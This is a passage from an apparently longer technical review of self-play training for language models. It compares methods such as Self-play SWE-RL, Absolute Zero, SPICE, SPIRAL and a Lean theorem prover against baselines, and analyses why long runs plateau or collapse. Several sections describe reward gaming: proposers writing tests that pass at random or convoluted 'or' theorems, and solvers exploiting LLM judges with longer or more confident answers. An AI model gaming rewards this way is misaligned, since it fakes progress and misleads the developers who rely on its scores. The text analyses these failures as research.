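
Self-play tends to expose such weaknesses, because a copy earns reward by exploiting them. But if each new version learns only to beat the last one, play can go in circles, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. In 1951 the mathematician Julia Robinson proved that the players' average play in a two-player zero-sum game approaches equilibrium if each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far. Bansal and colleagues applied a similar idea by training against a mixture of older versions. Neither theorem ensures that a large language model in ordinary training will reach an equilibrium.

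The guarantee no longer holds when both sides can gain. Suppose two negotiators have to divide ten coins, and each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to ten or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything.

Two copies trained together might settle on five coins each. This is an equilibrium, since a copy that asked for six would get nothing and one that asked for four would get one coin fewer. But eight and two is also an equilibrium, and another pair of copies might settle on that. If a negotiator that always asks for five meets one that learned to ask for eight, their demands add up to 13 and both get nothing, because they are playing parts of different equilibria.

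No other demand would have been safe, because an opponent who insists on all ten coins leaves nothing for anyone else. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, equilibrium strategies from separate training runs secure the same average result against each other. This guarantee also fails with three or more players, even if their rewards add up to zero, because two of them can gain at the third's expense.

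Most of what people want from a general-purpose model is closer to dividing the coins than to playing Go, so a model's success with its own copy is weak evidence that it will do well with people or with other systems. Liu and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their negotiation game by scoring it as a win, a draw or a loss. That makes the game zero-sum, so a deal that benefits both sides adds nothing to their combined reward, and the model learns to beat its partner. The theoretical guarantee therefore comes with the kind of competition that confinement would exclude.

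The zero-sum guarantee is less useful when one player writes tasks for the other. At equilibrium in Kuba and colleagues' basic game, the solver would do as well as possible on the hardest instructions the proposer could find, many of which might be impossible. It could still do poorly on ordinary requests.

Other guarantees are possible under stronger assumptions. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) study a prover and a theorem-writer, which they call "two cooperating agents". They prove that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well enough connected and the prover generalises from one to the next as they assume. The result applies to an idealised prover and does not show whether real models meet these conditions.

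### Placing an unfamiliar method

Researchers' own labels are a poor guide to how competitive a method is. Kuba and colleagues present their proposer and solver as players in a competitive game, while Chen and Li describe a similar pair of roles as cooperation. The reward formula is more reliable. These questions, asked in order, are usually enough to place a method:

1. Did people write all the tasks? If so, it is ordinary training on human-written tasks.
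2. Does whatever supplies the tasks or the opposing moves learn from the solver's results? If not, it is a fixed proposer.
3. If the solver had failed once more, could another copy's reward have gone up? If not, and the reward depends on how much a task helps the solver, the proposer gains from progress.
4. If it could, do the two copies' rewards always add up to zero? If so, it is a zero-sum game. Otherwise the proposer gains from difficulty.

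*SPADE* (2026) outlines two methods that make good test cases. One has copies of a model play Adversarial Taboo, a zero-sum word game in which one player tries to make the other say a secret word without realising it. The other, Tool-R0, rewards a proposer for tasks whose solve rate falls within a chosen band. When a task is too easy, more failures can bring its solve rate into the band, so the proposer can gain by making tasks harder, though less than under the Absolute Zero rule.

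The SPICE method is easier to misclassify because it relies on documents that people wrote. According to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), its proposer turns the documents into questions and is rewarded when the solver's answers vary by the right amount. SPICE therefore also has a proposer that gains from difficulty, even though people supplied the facts.

The simplified reward that Wei and colleagues tested is hard to classify. The proposer keeps changing because it shares a network with the solver, but it is rewarded only for producing a valid bug. No copy gains from another's failure, so this setup is as free of competition as AlphaProof's, where the proposer is fixed.

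## Measuring what self-play adds over the best alternative

Researchers usually report how much self-play improved a model over its starting point. How much general-purpose models would lose without self-play depends instead on how far it outperforms the methods developers could still use, such as reinforcement learning on human-prepared tasks.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

In a fair comparison, copies of the same model train with the same amount of computation in the same environments, and only the source of the tasks differs. Suppose a model scores 40 before training. One copy scores 47 after training on human-made tasks, and another scores 50 after competitive self-play. Self-play raises the score by 10 points, but that is only 3 more than human-made tasks do. Suppose a third copy trains on tasks from a proposer that gets no reward when the solver fails, and scores 49. Then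 competition adds 1 of the 3 points, and the other 2 come from having a model supply the tasks.

The pretrained model is a weak baseline because almost any further training improves it. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used four different methods to train Qwen3-4B-Base, Alibaba's pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. The model solved 72.6% of the school word problems in the GSM8K test before this training, and between 89.3% and 92.7% afterwards, depending on the method. Most of that improvement can't be due to anything unique to one method. All four probably give the model practice at answering questions in the form a test expects, which it gets little of during pretraining.

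Borrowing a baseline from another paper doesn't work well either. On the Minerva Math test, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 42.3% before training in the SPICE experiments but only 29.4% in those on SPIRAL, the method in which a model plays zero-sum games against itself. SPIRAL then raised the score to 42.6%, almost the same as the SPICE baseline. Differences in prompts and scoring can evidently affect the score as much as training does, so researchers need to run the baseline themselves under the same conditions.

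The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Their scores are useful for comparing training methods, but they don't show what the best AI systems can do.

### Planting and repairing bugs

The experiment that comes closest to this standard is Self-play SWE-RL, in which Wei and colleagues had one model plant bugs in software and repair them. They used Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters from Meta, in a version that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. One round works like this:

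1. The proposer explores a software project, chooses tests that currently pass and writes a script to run them.
2. It removes code from several files and confirms that some of the tests now fail.
3. It deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage, and saves this change separately. Automatic checks reject bugs that don't behave as claimed.
4. The solver tries to repair the project. The saved change to the tests specifies what is wrong, and there is no written description of the bug.
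5. A program restores the original tests and runs them. The solver earns +1 if they all pass and −1 otherwise.

Some failed repairs become the basis for new bugs, so the solver also practises on code that it has damaged further. The same network creates and repairs the bugs, and training in either role changes it.

The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning with the same model and software projects. Unlike self-play, it had human-written descriptions of real issues and human-written tests for checking repairs. Both runs lasted 150 training steps and covered about 2.5 billion tokens.

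Wei and colleagues then tested the models on two collections of real software issues, with one attempt per issue. Self-play raised the score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (about 52 more of its 500 issues solved) and by 7.8 points on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro (about 57 more of 731). The self-play model stayed ahead of the baseline on both collections throughout training, even though the test issues came with written descriptions, which the baseline had practised on and the self-play model had not.

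The 10.4 and 7.8 points are gains over the starting model, but the lead over the baseline, which Wei and colleagues show as the gap between two curves, is more relevant. They estimate the standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at around 2 points, so a lead of 2 or 3 points at any one step could be luck. The lead lasted, which is reassuring, although results from successive versions of the same model are not independent evidence.

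Self-play SWE-RL also relied on a lot of human work. People had written the projects and their tests, and the most successful way of planting bugs sometimes undid past changes recorded in a project's history. Self-play replaced the work of turning a project into practice tasks, each with a description and a way to check the answer.

### Separating the supply of tasks from the competitive reward

Wei and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When the model trained only on planting bugs, it got worse. When it trained only on repairing bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, it did less well than with full self-play, even though the saved bugs were valid, solvable and free of duplicates. The researchers attribute the difference to the changing supply of tasks in full self-play and to what a model learns by planting bugs, such as which code a test depends on. The repair-only run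 lacked both, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The competitive part of the reward mattered much less. Performance was almost the same when the proposer was rewarded only for valid bugs, regardless of what the solver did with them. The tasks still changed during this run because the proposer and solver shared a network.

The solver's results were a poor guide for the proposer. If the solver fixes a bug 25% of the time, the proposer should earn about 0.55 for it. But in 10% of cases, all eight attempts will fail and the proposer will earn −0.8. In another 11%, at least four will succeed and it will earn 0.1 or less. The proposer would need many similar bugs to learn which features made them the right difficulty.

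The method of planting bugs seems to have mattered more. When the prompt simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least. Removing large pieces of code worked better because the solver had to rebuild what was missing. Mixing these removals with bugs from the project's history worked best.

A proposer that was very good at earning the competitive reward might even ruin the training. Wei and colleagues point out that it could write a test that passes at random about 20% of the time. The solve rate would then be close to ideal for the proposer, but the solver couldn't improve its results by learning. They recommend tying the proposer to varied real code and keeping it close to its original instructions.

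In this experiment, the advantage over a fixed set of bugs came from the changing supply of tasks, the practice in planting bugs, or both. The competitive reward for the solver's failures added little. A developer could have dropped that reward and kept nearly all of the gain, but would have lost the whole lead over the baseline by giving up self-made tasks.

### Repeating the experiment with other models

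Later teams got smaller gains from Self-play SWE-RL. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tried it on a 9-billion-parameter model, using 36,000 self-made tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose 4.4 points, from 42.6% to 47.0%, compared with the original gain of 10.4 points.

Xiao and colleagues' own method reached 50.4% with the same number of tasks. Like CompassPlay, it rewards the proposer for helping the solver make progress on a set of trusted problems, not for the solver's failures. But they also used a 27-billion-parameter model to summarise the solver's past mistakes and successes for the proposer, so the better reward may explain only part of the 3.4-point lead.

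*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reimplementation of Self-play SWE-RL with methods that don't use self-play. They started with a 30-billion-parameter programming model that scored 27.7% on SWE-Bench Pro. Three rounds of self-play raised its score to 29.1%. Two methods without self-play did better, at 31.1% and 30.8%, but both had help from stronger models and used thousands of training problems, while self-play began with 101 issues.

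The order was different on a test of command-line work that none of the training had covered. Self-play raised the score from 11.0% to 13.1%, but training on a stronger model's successful repairs lowered it to 9.8%. These differences are small compared with the variation of about 2 points between repeated tests, so they are only a hint that practice on self-made tasks transfers better than imitation.

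Most of the self-made tasks in this experiment taught the model nothing. Liang and colleagues examined 63 planted bugs, with four repair attempts at each. The model failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on 3, so it could learn only from the 13 with mixed results. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once, so those bugs were solvable.

In the original experiment, Wei and colleagues used 512 processors for a typical run and started with a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues started with a finished product, which may have had less left to gain. Still, the claim that self-play beats human-made tasks in software engineering depends mainly on one large experiment, and the smaller experiments have not matched its result.

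### Self-written puzzles and questions

Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves puzzles about short Python programs, is often cited as proof that self-play can beat human data. A version with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4 across programming and mathematics tests. The best competing model in the main comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, scored 48.6. The two were trained from different starting models, so the table uses Zhao and colleagues' published results to compare models with the same starting point.

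| Starting model | Before training | After Absolute Zero | Best rival trained on curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Absolute Zero is well ahead on the first model and slightly behind on the other two. Even the large lead needs careful interpretation, because the rival in that row had practised only on programming problems and mathematics makes up half the score. Absolute Zero led by 61.6 to 60.0 in programming and by 39.1 to 28.5 in mathematics. This shows that puzzles about code can improve a model's mathematics more than a curated set of programming problems can. A developer choosing a training method would want to know how self-play compares with a mixture of human-written problems in both subjects, using the same amount of computation. Different teams had trained the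 rivals, so the amount of computation also differed.

Zhao and colleagues also found that larger models gained more. The improvement was 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. They had no rivals to compare with the 3-billion and 14-billion models. The 14-billion model also started with a lower mathematics score (20.2) than the 7-billion model (23.9), which suggests that the test understated its initial ability. Some of its gain may have come from learning to show that ability.

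In SPICE, the proposer takes a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Early in training, a proposer that had read about the solar system asked for the diameter of the Moon. Later, from the same passage, it asked how far an alien planet must be from its star if the planet's moon exactly covers the star during an eclipse.

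Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with Absolute Zero and with R-Zero, which counts the solver's most common answer as correct. They also included a version in which a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions and the model in training only answered them. They ran all the methods themselves and averaged the scores over 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Starting model | Before training | Fixed question-writer | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
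|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 43.0 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE improved the four models by 5.7 to 11.9 points over their starting scores, but it beat the fixed question-writer by only 1.9 to 4.2 points. On average, the fixed question-writer achieved 64% of SPICE's gain. R-Zero scored higher than the fixed question-writer on two models and lower on the other two. Absolute Zero beat the fixed question-writer by about 1 point on three models and trailed it by 2.3 points on the fourth.

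The fixed writer had the advantage of being much larger than the models trained on its questions. It is also only a substitute for the baseline that matters most here, a good set of human-written questions. Liu and colleagues write that SPICE beats standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but none of the methods in their main comparison trains on questions written by people. Their results therefore can't show whether SPICE, R-Zero or Absolute Zero would beat that baseline.

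In a separate comparison on the 4-billion-parameter model, SPICE scored 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them. So a large part of its advantage over other kinds of self-play came from text that people had written, even though nobody had turned that text into questions.

The choice of reward for the proposer mattered more here than in Self-play SWE-RL. The 4-billion-parameter model did best with SPICE's own rule, which favours tasks of medium difficulty, averaging 50.6 in mathematics and 35.0 in general reasoning. A flat reward for any task that was neither trivial nor impossible gave 48.6 and 31.6. Absolute Zero's rule, which favours harder tasks and is the most competitive of the three, did worst, at 48.2 and 30.8.

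This ranking may not hold elsewhere. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) replaced Absolute Zero's rule with R-Zero's, which also favours medium difficulty, and left the rest of Absolute Zero unchanged. Accuracy fell by 2%. The best difficulty probably depends on the kind of task and the rest of the training method. The choice of rule can still matter a good deal. In the SPICE experiments, replacing Absolute Zero's rule with SPICE's raised the overall average from 40.7 to 44.9, which is nearly half of SPICE's 9.1-point gain over the untrained model.

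### Games that improve mathematics

In SPIRAL, the supply of tasks is hard to separate from the competition, because playing the opponent is the task. Liu and colleagues trained models for 400 steps on tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation, then tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. The games contained no mathematics problems.

To keep training stable, the training program corrects for the advantage of each seat. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe wins more often, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. For each game and seat, the program keeps a running average of past rewards and subtracts it from the new reward. If the first player has averaged 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a draw as −0.3. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on the question sets fell.

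With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 34.0 to 44.5 on average, and the 8-billion-parameter version from 39.5 to 49.6. Training on the poker game alone raised the smaller model to 43.4. Models with more prior training improved much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason on the output of DeepSeek's R1 gained 1.4, from 60.4 to 61.8.

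Liu and colleagues compared SPIRAL with other ways of learning from the same games. Training on 25,000 games played by a 32-billion-parameter model brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 39.7, about halfway to the self-play result. A learner trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from losing every game to winning 62.5% of them, but its reasoning scores also improved less than with self-play. In self-play the win rate stayed near 50% because the opponent improved too.

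These comparisons support training against an opponent that adapts. They don't show that competition is necessary, since Liu and colleagues didn't try a cooperative game in which the partner also kept improving. They also didn't train a model directly on human-written mathematics problems, the usual way to improve a model's mathematics. SPIRAL is therefore good evidence that competitive games can improve a small model's reasoning, but it provides no estimate of what a developer would lose by avoiding them.

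### New abilities or greater reliability

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or that it now more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these by giving the model many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a certain problem on one attempt from 5% to 50%. With one attempt, the trained model is ten times as likely to succeed. With 100 attempts, the untrained model has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once, so the difference almost disappears. But if the untrained model could never solve the problem, extra attempts wouldn't help.

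Chae and colleagues applied this test to Absolute Zero models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts. With many attempts, the untrained models caught up and moved slightly ahead, although that lead was not statistically significant. Self-play had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. It seemed to shrink the range of problems a model could solve by less than ordinary reinforcement learning has in other studies.

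Nobody has run this test on all the methods, but their designs give some clues. R-Zero rewards the solver for giving its own most common answer, so on any single question it makes the model more consistent and can't favour a correct answer that the model rarely gives. SPICE takes its answers from documents, so it can reward a correct answer that the model rarely gives and could in principle teach the model new facts. Its published scores mostly come from single attempts, which can't show whether this happened.

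SPIRAL's models must have drawn their mathematical knowledge from earlier training, since the games contained none. Liu and colleagues used another AI model to look for patterns of reasoning in the games and in solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, it found the models working through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and calculating expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These results, and the small gain for the model that had already learned to reason, fit the view that the games encouraged useful habits the models already had.

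Self-play SWE-RL is harder to judge, because Wei and colleagues tested it with only one attempt at each issue. Results from Liang and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from bugs it can't yet repair. Their model failed to repair five bugs in four attempts each. After brief training on a stronger model's successful repairs, it could sometimes repair three of them. With self-play alone, it would have had no successful repair to learn from. But four failures don't prove that a model can't do a task, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails four times in a row about 66% of the time.

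Greater reliability can still matter a lot. A model that gets each step of a 20-step job right 90% of the time completes the job only about 12% of the time, if errors are independent and it can't correct them. At 99% per step, it completes the job about 82% of the time. Where a verifier can recognise a correct answer, a developer can often get a similar benefit by running a less reliable model many times, though this costs more. Extra attempts are much less useful in work that can't be checked automatically, because someone still has to pick the right one.

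Chae and colleagues go further, arguing that self-play can never take a model beyond the solutions its starting version could produce. Strictly speaking, that limit rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability. In practice, a solution with a one-in-a-billion chance won't appear in eight attempts, so training can't reinforce it directly. But learning to solve easier problems can make that solution more likely later. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and became stronger than any human player, although it had exact rules and a powerful search. A language model might also reach new abilities in stages, if its tasks stay useful and it keeps improving for long enough.

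## Checking whether the gains last in long training runs

In principle, self-play can improve a model indefinitely, because as the solver gets better, the proposer sets it harder tasks, which make it better still. Most experiments with language models are too short to test this. They last a few hundred training steps, or three to five rounds in which the proposer and the solver take turns training.

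In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each on a model with 4 billion parameters. The methods included R-Zero, which counts the solver's most common answer as correct, and Absolute Zero, which checks answers by running code. With every method, the model improved, levelled off and then got worse. With R-Zero, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15.

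Extra attempts didn't make up for the loss, and the later rounds narrowed what the model could do as well as making it less reliable. Between the same two rounds, the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the number of different correct solutions it found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that trained on their own answers. The average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds added little or lowered it.

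### How the tasks stop being useful

One cause is repetition. R-Zero reduces the proposer's reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch, but *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps in this penalty. It compares only the wording, so it treats a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels as different even if the same equations solve both. It also ignores earlier batches, so the proposer can return to a template that previously earned a high reward.

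Over five rounds of R-Zero, the share of questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, even though the repetition penalty shrank, which would normally suggest more varied questions. The solver's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9, almost back to the 42.6 it had before training.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured the same narrowing by sorting questions into 128 topic groups. The untrained model's questions covered 89 groups, but after R-Zero they covered 65. One group contained 951 questions, nearly all of which asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

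More variety helps, but it hasn't solved the problem. Mishra rewarded the proposer for questions on rare topics, which raised coverage to 107 groups, but accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by only 1.4 points. Li and colleagues kept a record of all past questions and compared the methods needed to solve them. Their model improved in all five rounds, reaching 52.6. But when Wang and colleagues ran six methods for 15 rounds, including Li's, Li's method also peaked and then declined.

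*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that R-Zero's proposer stagnates early, at about the time the solver stops improving, and suggests that a difference between games and language is responsible. One plausible difference is that a game opponent learns to counter a repeated trick, while a proposer can keep using the same template as long as the solver's results on it stay mixed.

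A proposer can also write tasks that have no reliable answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write Python programs and predict their output. Some programs print something different each time they run, for example because they list the members of a set in no fixed order. A filter ran each program twice and rejected any that failed or gave two different outputs. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%, depending on the reward. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% in all four runs, including those that rewarded the solver for matching a program's real output.

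Some of these runs rewarded the solver for giving the same answer repeatedly. If 12 of its 16 answers to a question are 7 and the other 4 are 9, each 7 earns 12/16, or 0.75, and each 9 earns 0.25, regardless of which is correct. Training makes 7 more common until all 16 answers agree, and then learning stops. Without the filter, this took about 200 steps, after which the model almost always gave consistent but wrong answers.

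The filter prevented this collapse, but even in stable runs the solver stopped improving because the proposer could generate only a limited number of new problems.

### A long run in theorem proving

Bailey and colleagues designed their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, for much longer training. It uses a proposer, a solver and a guide, all of which start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem prover with 7 billion parameters. The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 statements in Lean, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. The researchers had first removed statements that existing provers found easy and those that seemed impossible to prove. Each round has four steps:

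1. For every statement that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each original statement and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores the new theorems for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs. The proposer's reward is the solver's failure rate multiplied by the guide's score, or zero if every attempt fails. The guide doesn't change.

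The guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance ranges from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the theorem's conclusion ranges from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. A directly useful theorem with a simple conclusion might score 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. A theorem whose conclusion has a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero, however relevant it is.

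Without the guide, the proposer learned to write convoluted theorems, usually by joining several unrelated claims with "or". Such a theorem is true if any one claim is true, so the solver has to find one it can prove. That makes failure more likely, but the solver learns little that would help with the original statement. Late in the run without the guide, more than 80% of the new theorems had conclusions of this kind, compared with fewer than 10% of the original statements. The conclusions had also become nearly ten times as long.

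The unguided proposer gave the solver more theorems to practise on than the guided one did, but the solver proved fewer of the original statements. The guided proposer was still writing useful theorems after 195 rounds. For example, for one geometry statement that has to be split into cases, it wrote a version that assumed a particular order for the side lengths.

A shorter experiment would have missed the flood of convoluted theorems, which began only after about 4 million proof attempts. It might also have made STP, an earlier self-play method for Lean, look better than Self-Guided Self-Play, which overtook it only after about a million attempts.

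The solver can also stall self-play by becoming too predictable. Suppose it has a 30% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If its attempts vary, eight attempts will include both successes and failures 94% of the time, and the proposer can get a reward. If the solver writes the same proof every time, all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it can't learn which theorems are useful.

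This happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and self-play reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO alone. In their main runs, they instead trained the solver only on theorems it proved in at most half its attempts, and its proofs stayed varied.

### How high the ceiling was

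To compare methods, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of original statements that the solver had proved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the share proved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the share proved is halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how quickly the curve rises toward A.

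The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same statements had a ceiling about 7% lower than the run with the guide. This was a strong baseline, because the researchers had tuned three algorithms and used the best one. The guide's own contribution is less certain, because it raised the ceiling by only 1.6 points, and the ceiling varied by about 1.1 points when the researchers left out random halves of the data. But the run with the guide was ahead at every stage, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

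Ordinary training left 1,346 statements unproved after 4 million attempts. Self-play proved almost 10% of these, or about 130, after 8 million attempts. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of self-play because it had twice as many attempts. The researchers also chose these statements because ordinary training had failed on them, and a second ordinary run would probably have proved a few by chance.

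Better evidence that self-play helped is that it passed the ceiling estimated for ordinary training in fewer than 80 rounds. At the run's average pace, 80 rounds would take about 2.5 million attempts, compared with the 4 million that ordinary training had.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had also proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover. This doesn't mean the smaller model had become the better prover, because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and the larger model had made only four.

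The experiment also doesn't show that self-play can improve a model without limit. The formula assumes a ceiling, so fitting it can't show whether one exists. If the estimate of 67.1% is right, about a third of the statements would stay unproved however long training continued. Some of them may be impossible to prove, because a program translated them into Lean and another AI model screened the translations for faults. The estimate is also a forecast, since the published counts imply that self-play had proved at most about 63.5% of the statements after 8 million attempts.

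Two further variants show what the method depended on. In one, the proposer had no guide and didn't see the unproved statements. It wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary training. In the other, the proposer saw the statements but wasn't trained, much like the fixed proposer in AlphaProof. The solver did better than with ordinary training, but worse than with a trained proposer that saw the statements, even one without a guide. It soon mastered the kind of theorem the fixed proposer wrote, so it had less and less to learn from.

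In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) also found that training the proposer helps the solver. Their method teaches small models to use software tools, and when they froze the proposer, the solver's average score fell from 47.8 to 41.7.

Bailey and colleagues didn't test a trained proposer that was rewarded only for the guide's score. Their results therefore favour a proposer that keeps learning, but don't show that it has to be rewarded for the solver's failures.

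The guide also contained a good deal of human judgement. During a long trial run, the researchers read the proposer's theorems and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. They expect a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes an intermediate theorem useful will change as the solver improves.

### Conditions for steady growth

Chen and Li set out conditions under which these failures would not stop a theorem prover. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them only if every prover of the type under study has a similar chance of proving both. Their proof of exponential growth assumes the following:

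1. Training starts with theorems whose proofs are known.
2. After training on examples from a collection of theorems, the prover succeeds at a rate of at least p on all but a small share ε of that collection.
3. Success rates on linked theorems differ by at most p/2. If p is 50%, a prover that reaches this rate on one theorem proves each of its neighbours at least 25% of the time.
4. The proposer can find all the neighbours of any theorem. In the simplest case, it picks one of them at random.
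5. The network is infinite, and at least a fraction 1/κ of the links from any finite group of theorems lead outside the group.

The guaranteed number of theorems that the prover can prove then grows in each round by a factor of

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

For example, if at least half the links always lead outside, κ is 2. If ε is 5%, the factor is (0.95/0.875)², or about 1.18, which gives roughly five times as many theorems after ten rounds. If ε is 12.5% or more, the formula no longer guarantees any growth.

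The third assumption is probably the hardest to meet, because a small change to a theorem can require an entirely new idea. A growing count of proved theorems can also mean very little, since a prover could go on forever proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts all the theorems within a few links of one that the prover can prove. If two provers can prove the same number of theorems, the one whose theorems are more spread out usually scores higher.

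Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They define learnable information as the patterns that a model of limited size, with limited computation, can extract from data. They argue that a model of fixed size, working only from what it already knows, will run out of such patterns. To keep improving, it needs to get larger or use more computation, and to take in information from outside. It also has to get better at writing and checking tasks as it gets better at solving them.

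Some results fit this account. After self-play had stalled, Wang and colleagues added outside problems similar to those the model was getting wrong, and the model's average mathematics score rose by 2.1 points. Acikgoz and colleagues found that their smaller models peaked around the third of five rounds, while their 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end. That model may just have been learning more slowly, though. It gained 4.5 points in the first three rounds, compared with 23 for a model half its size.

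### Signs of a plateau

Rising reward is not a reliable sign of progress. Pu and colleagues showed this by letting through 5% of the faulty programs their filter would normally have rejected. The gap between how often the solver's answers agreed with each other and how often they were right grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test problems held steady. Accuracy began to collapse only when they let through many more faulty programs. A developer could catch the growing gap early by independently checking a sample of training answers.

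Wang and colleagues developed a warning sign that doesn't need correct answers. After each round, they train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how badly it predicts the text of the next round. Their measure is

gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

If the losses are 1.35 and 1.20, the gain is 0.15. A gain near zero means the new round looks much like the last one. In all six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping training once the gain had stayed that low for two rounds raised the average accuracy of the final models from 39.0% to 46.3%. Choosing the best round in hindsight would have added less than one more percentage point.

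However, this measure detects unfamiliar text, which isn't always useful. A proposer could keep the gain high by writing longer and stranger theorems in every round while the solver learned nothing. It is safer to also test the model regularly on a fixed set of problems that it never trains on. These tests need both single and repeated attempts, because a model can become more consistent while the range of problems it can solve shrinks.

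Solve rates can help identify the cause of a plateau. If most tasks have a solve rate of 0 or 1, the solver may have become too predictable, or the proposer may be setting tasks that are too easy or too hard. If solve rates are well spread but test scores have stopped rising, the tasks are probably repetitive or irrelevant. The run without a guide was moving toward this second pattern, producing more and more solvable theorems that did little to help with the original statements.

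### General-purpose models

None of these runs shows open-ended gains in a general-purpose model. The longest one trained a theorem prover so specialised that at first it wrote new theorems in the required format only about half the time. The general-purpose models in the other experiments were small and trained for 15 rounds at most. Leading developers may have done longer runs that they haven't published. To demonstrate open-ended gains, they would have to train a general-purpose model in several subjects for much longer. Its scores on new problems would have to keep rising after gains from ordinary training with the same amount of computation had levelled off.

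Yu and colleagues surveyed research on self-play in language models and found that most of it covers subjects where a program can check the answers. In other subjects, another model usually has to judge the answers, and a long run gives the solver many chances to find the judge's mistakes.

Nine possible judges were tested on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. On average, the judges preferred the better answer 36% to 54% of the time. Written marking criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%, so even the best judge chose wrongly about one time in six. A solver trained against such a judge could keep raising its reward by writing longer or more confident answers that were no better.

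Open-ended conversation may also lose variety. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites evidence that when copies of a language model talk to each other for many turns, their conversations drift towards the same few patterns, whatever the original topic.

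## Judging what competition teaches a general model

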